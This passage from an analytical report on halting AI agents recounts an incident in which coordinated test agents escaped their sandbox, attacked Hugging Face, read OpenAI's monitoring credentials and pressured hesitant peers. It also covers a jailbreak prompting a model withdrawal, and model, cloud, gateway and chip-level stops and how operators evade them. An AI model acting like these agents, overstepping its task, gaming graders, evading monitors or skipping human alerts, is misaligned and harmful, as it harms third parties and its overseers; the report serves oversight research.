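| 19 July | Unusual use of accounts linked to the server | Began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert | Took control of a research cluster during those hours |

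The response on 5 July was a real interruption, and it might have been enough if OpenAI had investigated the agents as closely as it investigated the server. Staff removed a shared credential, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control and reported the flaw to the server software's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. But on-call responders had traced the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. Neither finding seems to have reached the people deciding whether to restart.

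Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not undo what the models had learned. The research model that later led the attack had trained while the board existed, and its agents soon built another. The earliest transcripts METR studied from the new runs begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents had regained internet access by 00:06 on 8 July.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July. It would have helped only if OpenAI had also found out why its agents were cooperating before it started more of them. Similarly, much of the trouble at the stock exchanges in August 2015 came from how they restarted trading.

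### Why the June run continued

OpenAI has not explained the decision of 27 June, and several explanations fit the facts. It reports that on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", but does not say whom they advised, what would have justified a stop, or whether anybody weighed the consequences.

Responders may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. Agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so a tool that detects hacking will probably flag them often. The target should have stood out, because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network. To judge how serious that was, responders needed to know the test's intended boundaries, and the researchers who ran it would have known these best. Fewer of them may have been available because 27 June was a Saturday.

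The staff also seem to have lacked clear rules, much as Knight's technicians had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a statement that accompanied the technical report, promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

OpenAI could stop its tests, but doing so was slow. Staff started halting runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July and did not completely block new ones until the next day. The company is now building a tool that can find and halt tests by agent type or by task. A responder in June who was unsure of the danger would also have had to consider how cumbersome it was to stop the tests.

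Neither OpenAI nor METR reports any pressure to keep the run going, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI was describing its own conduct, and METR had agreed to study the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Companies have a commercial reason to finish the tests that precede a release, and staff may feel pressure to do so without being ordered to.

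Even so, a pause in June would have been less disruptive than stopping a product, because the agents in the test served no customers. OpenAI would have lost some computing time and had to wait for its results. The security work after the incident was far more expensive, and OpenAI wrote that it came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

The company described its own responsibility slightly differently in the two documents it published on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying statement that they "should have".

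### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that run its live service. That afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to administrator-level access to several clusters, or groups of linked servers. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

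Accounts of the incident give different starting dates because the agents did not go straight to Hugging Face. They reached the internet on 8 July and took over a customer's application on the cloud host Modal on 9 July, which gave them a base for the later attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's chronology runs from 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about two and a half days of that period.

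METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with stronger safeguards.

These figures are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR warned that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

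### Why the agents did not restrain themselves

Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. The test included 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings to get an answer.

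The agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had and received full marks.

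Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Others held back in some respects. One agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers but chose not to, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent always sent destructive commands to the company's cloud services with a setting that only simulates the result.

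This restraint may have limited the damage, but it did not stop the intrusion. Ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% soon joined in.

Other agents could also get a hesitant agent to continue. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The agents had developed their own orders to hold, stop or veto an action, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. But a signature could confirm only which agent sent an order, and no agent had the right to authorise an attack.

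None of the agents alerted a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered reporting what they saw. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no way to report it and did not look for one. A well-publicised way to report problems might therefore have helped, since an agent unwilling to join the attack could have given OpenAI's staff a reason to stop it.

The incident does not show whether these agents would have resisted an order to stop, because nobody gave them one. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when asked, yet agents running on it took part in the intrusion. Obeying a stop order and recognising when to stop without one seem to be different abilities, and developers would need to test for both.

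The operator's set-up also affects how much restraint a model shows. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI needed to remove the filters on hacking to measure what its models could do, but it is less clear that it had to remove the instructions that keep them within bounds. Removing those instructions made OpenAI rely more on the sandbox and the staff watching it.

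### What Hugging Face could stop

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and it detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws that the agents had used to get in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen credentials. The company also contacted Modal, which locked the agents out of the application they had been using as a base.

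These measures, like an exchange's circuit breaker, worked without anyone identifying the attacker. Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it when it published its disclosure on 16 July. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Safeguards on other companies' models hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters, which refuse anything that resembles misuse, could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The agents that carried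 out the attack had no such filters, because OpenAI had turned them off for the test.

Hugging Face may not have ended the attack alone. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended them, but could not establish what it was. The attack had already shrunk when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but those agents were still dangerous and had copied private source code earlier that day.

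The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers. One of them found that its Hugging Face credential no longer worked and posted a warning to the others. Over the next six days, agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they interfered with the tool, but agents that can obtain a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to switch it off.

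Only OpenAI could halt the agents, but it did not know they were responsible for the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report gives the later date. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them. The companies then realised they were investigating the same incident.

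Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear when, or whether they understood what it was. If they had recognised it on 13 July and called OpenAI, the agents might have stopped several days earlier.

### Finding every copy

OpenAI took ten days to complete the shutdown. Staff began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and by 23 July they had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI owned the computers and had a company-wide response under way, so an operator with fewer resources could easily take longer.

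Ending a run also leaves behind whatever its agents have stored. During the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control without repeating the original break-in. Responders therefore had to stop the agents, remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

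### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

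OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because the company has since improved its ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

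The new rules for responding to an alert may therefore matter more than the monitors. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff traced the alert to real activity by agents but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have expected them to pause the run if it classed the alert as serious enough.

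Even under this rule, a pause could come an hour after a monitor detects a problem, because OpenAI's target for notifying staff allows up to another 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents took only 26 minutes to go from first obtaining Hugging Face's secrets to sharing its production credentials on the message board. The rule would work well if the monitor caught the preparations a day in advance, but an alert triggered by the break-in would come too late to prevent the theft.

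OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while people decide, as CME's automatic pause does. It would probably also halt some harmless tests, but that is a small drawback when researchers can run a test again.

The company is also trying to make its models more likely to stop by themselves. It is expanding training that rewards them for recognising a broken or impossible task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. In July, agents with an impossible task had little reason to do either, and many kept looking for another way to get the answer.

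## Stops held by API platforms, cloud providers and chip makers

Hugging Face locked the agents out of its servers in July 2026, but they kept running because OpenAI owned both the model and the computers. Most operators own neither. The invoice firm buys access to a model from one company, rents a server from another, and may route its agent's requests through software from a third. Each of these suppliers can halt at least part of the agent's work without the firm's consent. Chip makers cannot yet do this, but researchers have worked out how they might.

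| Control | Status in late 2026 | What the provider can see | Who else a stop affects | How the operator could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model account | In use | The text going to and from the model | Everyone who shares the account | Open another account or use another model |
| Shutting down a rented server | In use | The customer, the traffic and the load on the processors | Anyone relying on other programs on that server | Restart from a copy elsewhere |
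| Refusing tool calls at a gateway | In use, mostly within firms | Each request and the agent making it | Usually nobody | Find a route that avoids the gateway |
| Shared identifiers and separate entrances for agents | Mostly proposals | Which agent is calling and who runs it | Every agent using an entrance, if the service closes it | Pose as a human or as another agent |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Proposal | Which chips ask for renewal | Everyone using the chip | Use chips made without the control |

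### Suspending a model account

A company that sells access to a model is well placed to notice misuse, because every instruction to the model and every result the program feeds back to it passes through the company's servers. The company can see that an agent is probing a bank's network, for example, but not what the same agent does through another company's model. It can block an account almost immediately by rejecting its next request, but finding the right accounts takes longer.

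In 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to attack other organisations. According to Fortune (2025), Claude identified valuable databases, wrote code to break in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the targets included government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers broke into a small number of them. The bans therefore probably came too late for some victims.

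Banning accounts one at a time is also difficult, because an immediate ban on the first account may warn the attackers, while waiting to find the others lets the attack continue. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) acknowledges that malicious users continually look for ways around the company's safeguards. The company has since improved the software that flags this kind of attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. The company selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how often it catches misuse.

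A suspension affects everyone on the account. If a start-up sells an invoicing agent to 500 firms and runs them all through one account, one dishonest customer could cause the other 499 to lose service. The provider could instead block a pattern of use, such as requests that resemble hacking, across all its accounts. That would avoid suspending the start-up but obstruct people with a good reason to make such requests, like the Hugging Face investigators who could not get the commercial models to read their attack log.

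Those investigators switched to a model that they could run themselves, and an attacker can do the same. An operator without suitable computers can open an account under another name or connect its program to another provider's model. The program usually keeps its own record of the conversation, so the new model can continue where the old one stopped.

### Shutting down a server

A cloud host usually knows less about what an agent is doing. It can see who is paying, how hard the processors are working and where the data is going. But the program that runs an agent looks much like any other, and the model often runs on another company's servers. Hosts therefore depend heavily on complaints, like the one that led Modal to lock out OpenAI's agents.

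The host can disconnect a server from the network or switch it off within minutes of a complaint. Either measure may also stop the firm's payroll, if it runs on the same server as the invoice agent. Disconnecting the server is often better, because switching it off erases whatever the program held in memory and makes it harder to work out which payments went through. A determined operator will keep a copy of the program and restart it with another host, which has no reason to refuse unless the two hosts share information.

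*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes making cloud providers legally liable to give them a reason to ensure that the agents on their hardware are safe. It concedes that this would have limited effect if an AI system could easily manipulate or bypass the monitoring. Liability would probably be more effective with hosts that could investigate a suspicious customer but prefer not to.

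### Refusing a tool call

A gateway sits between an agent's program and its tools, like the gate that Khan tested. It checks each request against the agent's permissions before the action happens, then passes the request on or refuses it. It is the fastest and most precise control in the table, because software applies the rules in a fraction of a second and can refuse one payment while allowing the next.

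NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* sets out how such a checkpoint should work. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells AI chips and develops this kind of software, but the advice is sound. The operator should start the agent inside the controlled environment, because an agent that is given the gateway as just another tool can choose not to use it. Signs of unusual behaviour may reduce what an agent can do, but no signal should increase it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a platform that NVIDIA announced in September 2026 can also use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

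A gateway can still let harm through, because a request to pay a forged invoice looks the same as a request to pay a genuine one. A permitted request can also have effects that the gateway does not control. For example, if the invoice agent is allowed to rent servers, it could start a copy of itself on a server where nobody checks the copy's requests.

Even if the gateway works 99.9% of the time, it will be down for nearly nine hours a year, and the firm has to decide whether its agents should wait or carry on unchecked during that time. NVIDIA recommends choosing a safer state in advance, and notes that for some physical systems this may mean continuing under control rather than stopping abruptly.

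Most gateways belong to the operator, who installs them to restrain its own agents and can remove them, so they offer little protection against an operator who intends harm. A bank's checks on incoming orders offer more protection against a customer who intends harm, because the customer cannot remove them.

### Recognising an agent from one service to the next

A service that cuts off an agent protects only itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that malfunctions while gathering recommendations for its user, spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site can revoke the agent's token or block its IP address, but the agent can still go to sites it has not used before. The tokens do not reveal that the same agent is causing the trouble at each site.

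Under the proposal, an agent would carry the same identifier everywhere. Sites with complaints about the agent would report its identifier to the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user. The deployer could then see that several complaints concerned the same agent and shut it down. An identifier could also link an agent to the helpers it creates. If an agent used helpers at several companies to make scam calls, investigators could trace one helper back to the original agent and then find the others.

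The scheme depends on deployers responding to complaints, and Chan and colleagues accept that some may not. An attacker might copy another agent's identifier, so services would need a way to verify it, such as a digital signature. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials in areas such as financial transactions, with services still open to agents that have no identifier. Keeping services open is reasonable while few agents have identifiers, but an operator who wants to avoid being traced can run an agent without one.

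Companies can already identify agents within their own systems with products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. An identifier that every company recognises would need much wider agreement.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also propose an "agent channel", a separate entrance to online services for agents. If a malicious message were spreading from agent to agent and hijacking each one that read it, a bank could close its agent channel while people continued to use its website. Like an exchange halting all trading, the bank would not need to know which agents were at fault, but it would also lock out the invoice firm's healthy agent.

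This works only if agents use the channel. The bank could attract them by allowing more requests per minute there than on its website. That incentive may weaken as agents get better at using websites designed for people, so Chan and colleagues suggest that services may need to encourage agents to use such channels soon.

### Chips that stop without a licence

A more drastic proposal is to build the stop into the processors that AI models run on. An "off" signal cannot reliably reach a stolen chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that stop unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run.

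Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Renewal would work like this:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
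3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if the licence is valid, adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the number changes each time. Anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Adding 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip.

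The authoriser would learn which chips were requesting licences, but not what they were computing. It would need evidence from elsewhere to justify a stop, and Petrie leaves open who should decide and how. Refusing a licence would also halt all work on the chip, and in a data centre that work could belong to many customers.

This would be a slow way to stop an agent, since the chip can use up whatever allowance it already has. If each licence lasts a day and the authoriser decides to stop the chip at a random moment, it will run for another 12 hours on average, or three and a half days if licences last a week. By comparison, the PocketOS agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds. The allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so an owner could make a licence last longer by running the chip more slowly.

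Shorter licences would allow faster stops, but even a brief loss of contact with the authoriser could then halt legitimate users. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-delivered storage devices as a backup.

The secret key is another weak point. A thief could use it to authorise any number of chips, and destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each use, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

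Manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new chips, so chips already in use would be unaffected. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware already on chips, which would be quicker to introduce but more vulnerable to physical attack. The Center for a New American Security made a similar licensing proposal in 2024. Axios reports that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put such controls in every advanced chip. Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips at once, so it is better suited to stopping a hidden data centre than one misbehaving agent.

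### Private hardware, lost revenue and concentrated power

An operator who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer doesn't need an account with a model provider or a cloud host. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor an agent run this way. The services it contacts can still report it or refuse its requests. For example, a bank can reject an agent's payment order without knowing where the agent is running.

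Widely available models make a complete shutdown much harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how far AI would have to spread before an off switch became infeasible. One possible danger threshold it gives is a model that the world could not stop once anyone could download it. An agent might also spread without its operator's help. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 publication by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

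A provider that can stop an agent may not want to lose the income. Suppose a customer pays a cloud host $100,000 a month, and there is a 5% chance that the customer's agents will do $10 million of damage to other people that month. The expected damage is $500,000, so suspending the customer is worthwhile for society. But the host would be giving up $100,000 to prevent harm that falls on others. If the law made the host pay a fifth of any damage, its expected bill would also be $100,000, and it would break even by suspending the customer. Any larger share would make suspension the cheaper choice.

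The calculation leaves out reputation, which gives providers some reason to act even when they aren't legally liable. Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts even though the hackers were using its product. The conflict is likely to be sharper when the harm is less obvious than hacking. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies might hesitate to let users limit agent activities that earn the companies money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements.

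Stops are easier to organise when a few companies control most of the infrastructure, but this also gives those companies power over everyone else. A dominant agent developer could run an identity system that does not recognise competitors' agents. A government can also reach many users through one company, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026. Attackers also have an incentive to take over a powerful switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that human hackers could breach one, and that a misaligned AI system could use it to shut down other AI systems.

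Shared infrastructure can also spread a local mistake. Chan and colleagues recount how, in 2008, an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took the site down worldwide. The system that networks use to share routes for traffic had no way to verify the provider's false information. A more secure version has spread slowly because much of its benefit comes only once many networks adopt it. A flawed system for stopping agents could be just as hard to replace.

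### Several stops and their shared weaknesses

Because of these gaps, Perez calls for working stops at several sites. If one stop fails to halt part of an agentic system, another may succeed. The companies that control the sites would have a duty to keep their stops working and to use them when ordered. A regulator could hold the authority to order a halt. A plan drawn up before the agent went into service would bind everyone whose cooperation a stop requires.

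Suppose the model seller, the cloud host and the bank can each stop the invoice agent on their own, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that some shared cause disables all three 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases they fail independently, as before. The chance that nothing works is then

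0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times higher. Once there is a shared cause, improving the individual stops or adding more of them hardly helps.

| Arrangement | Chance that every stop fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent stops | 0.1% |
| Three stops with a 2% shared cause | 2.1% |
| The same, but each stop's own failure rate falls to 5% | 2.0% |
| The same as the second row, plus a fourth stop | 2.0% |
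| The same as the second row, but the shared cause falls to 1% | 1.1% |

The stops could fail together for a shared reason. The seller's control system and the gateway might run at the same cloud host, or all three companies might rely on the same stolen key or use the same monitor to decide when to act. Repeating a check does little good if it keeps missing the same attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested an automated monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. The other 12 were each caught at least once, so the overall detection rate was at least 23%. If the ten checks had been independent, even that rate would have left only about three attacks undetected in all ten, rather than 20.

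The calculation also assumes that any one stop is enough. Perez often considers a harder case, in which no single company can halt the whole system. If the agent has helpers at three cloud hosts and all three hosts must act, three independent stops that each work 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time. Adding sites therefore makes a full stop less likely when each site controls a different part of the agent instead of serving as a backup for the others.

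More sites also create more opportunities for mistakes. If three companies each have a 1% chance of wrongly halting an agent in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. Each additional company with the authority to order a stop also gives attackers another party to impersonate, so Perez would require a mechanism outside the agent's control to authenticate every order.

### The volunteers who fought Conficker

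Many organisations had to act together against the Conficker worm, a program that began copying itself between Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Each day, an infected machine calculated a list of 250 website addresses and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's owner needed to register only one to take control.

Researchers worked out how the worm produced its lists of addresses, so others could register or block them first. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's address system, brought together antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that manage and sell website addresses. These volunteers could cut the worm's owner off from infected machines without access to the machines themselves.

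In March 2009, a new version of the worm appeared that produced 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national and other domains. The volunteers needed help from organisations around the world to block them, and they largely got it. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and the worm's owner used this route in April. Blocking addresses also didn't remove the worm from infected machines. Their owners had to do that, and many machines remained infected for years.

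The group had no power over its members. One participant, whom Perez quotes from a later review, said it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Pressure would only have made them leave. Voluntary cooperation worked reasonably well because blocking an address was a small burden for most members and the worm was plainly malicious. Cloud hosts and model sellers might be less willing to cut off a paying customer whose agent was only suspected of causing harm.

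They would probably also have less time. The volunteers had about four weeks between the discovery of the new version and 1 April, when it was due to start using the longer list. OpenAI's agents took 26 minutes to obtain and share Hugging Face's credentials. Companies facing agents like those would need to agree beforehand whom to call, how to verify an order and who would act first.

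## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models: a government order carried out by the developer

Nobody could compel the volunteers who fought Conficker to cooperate, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, claiming the authority to do so. Anthropic was able to shut the models down itself and took them offline for every customer that night.

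### Three days on the market

The two models were versions of the same system. As Perez explains, Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers that checked each request and sent any that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

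At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Export controls restrict who may receive or use a technology. This directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

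Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A billing address does not show citizenship, and a business customer may have thousands of users whom Anthropic never deals with. Blocking foreign addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

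### The reason and the objections

The government has not published the directive, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from the company that objected to it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to police because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a hacker who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

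Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. It said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling every model with a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's own approach was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to watch for any that succeeded.

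The point about a general rule is hard to answer, since the government left GPT-5.5 and other models on the market. The evidence about this jailbreak is less conclusive. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling it minor, and a skilled user might find more with the technique than one demonstration showed. The government may also have had information it did not share. But it had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release and could have raised concerns then.

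Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such process existed. Perez notes that an executive order signed a week earlier did not say who could halt a deployment and expressly declined to authorise compulsory government approval of new models. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), members of both parties in the House of Representatives wrote on 18 June to demand the directive's legal justification.

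### A staged return

In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Then, on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to detect the technique. The Free Press Journal reports the company's figure that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. This would not be enough on its own against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

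1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and somebody who tries 100 times should attract attention, so the classifier's value depends partly on Anthropic's monitoring.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why the government had to withdraw the models from so many people.

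The new safeguard also has an ongoing drawback for programmers with no interest in hacking. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, noted that Fable would hand some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Perez thinks the restart deserves attention because it happened in stages and depended on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI barely address. OpenAI showed why this matters a week later, when it restarted its hacking tests and let its agents back onto the internet within a day.

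### What happened to the people who relied on the models

The disruption to customers is poorly documented. Anthropic apologised for it and described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but Fable had been public for only three days, so few firms can have depended on it yet. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would probably do far more damage. Customers also had to decide whether to wait or rebuild on another model without knowing how long the suspension would last, since Anthropic's status page still gave no return date on 22 June.

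If the invoice agent had been running on Fable 5, its next request would have failed that Friday evening, perhaps halfway through a batch. A firm that had named Opus 4.8 as a fallback could have carried on almost at once, though the new model might have handled the same instructions differently. If the firm had no fallback, its suppliers might have waited until somebody changed the program on Monday. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for this kind of shutdown.

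The organisations using Mythos 5 had less to fall back on, because the models Anthropic kept available were weaker. The government wanted to keep a hacking tool away from attackers, but for about two weeks it also took the tool away from people using it to find and repair flaws.

An earlier cut-off is better documented. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute described below, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used it. The health department told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which would have been more useful before the cut-off.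 The Defense Department had up to six months to replace Claude, while Anthropic's customers in June had a few hours at most.

### A stop that worked but was badly aimed

The June stop succeeded technically. Anthropic had not published either model's weights, so customers could not keep running the models on their own computers. The stop also did not depend on the models complying.

The directive was poorly matched to the danger because it restricted users by nationality, when the government's concern was a jailbreak technique. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak, while foreign nationals would have lost access even for harmless work such as spreadsheets. The government probably used export law because it was the power available. That law is designed to control what foreigners receive, and it treats giving controlled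 technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". Withdrawing the models from everyone also stopped American criminals from using the jailbreak, but it did much more harm to other users.

Anthropic might instead have sent more security-related requests to the weaker model, or suspended the accounts of people who used the jailbreak. It is unclear whether either measure would have been ready or sufficient on 12 June. If the danger is serious enough, a broad stop can be justified while a developer builds a narrower one. Outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was that serious, because the government has kept its evidence secret.

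The same secrecy made the order hard to review. To challenge a stop, a company or customer needs to know the reason and the legal basis, and needs someone independent who can overturn it. In June, the main review was a negotiation between Anthropic and the government that had ordered the stop. Urgency does not fully explain the secrecy or the lack of independent review, because a government can act first and give its reasons within days. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 procurement law, allows the government to act first when national security is urgently at stake, provided it then gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. The Defense Department used that law against Anthropic in March.

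### When the supplier is the danger

A company that can withdraw or change a model can also harm the people who rely on it. The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, feared that Anthropic might withdraw or change a model during a military operation.

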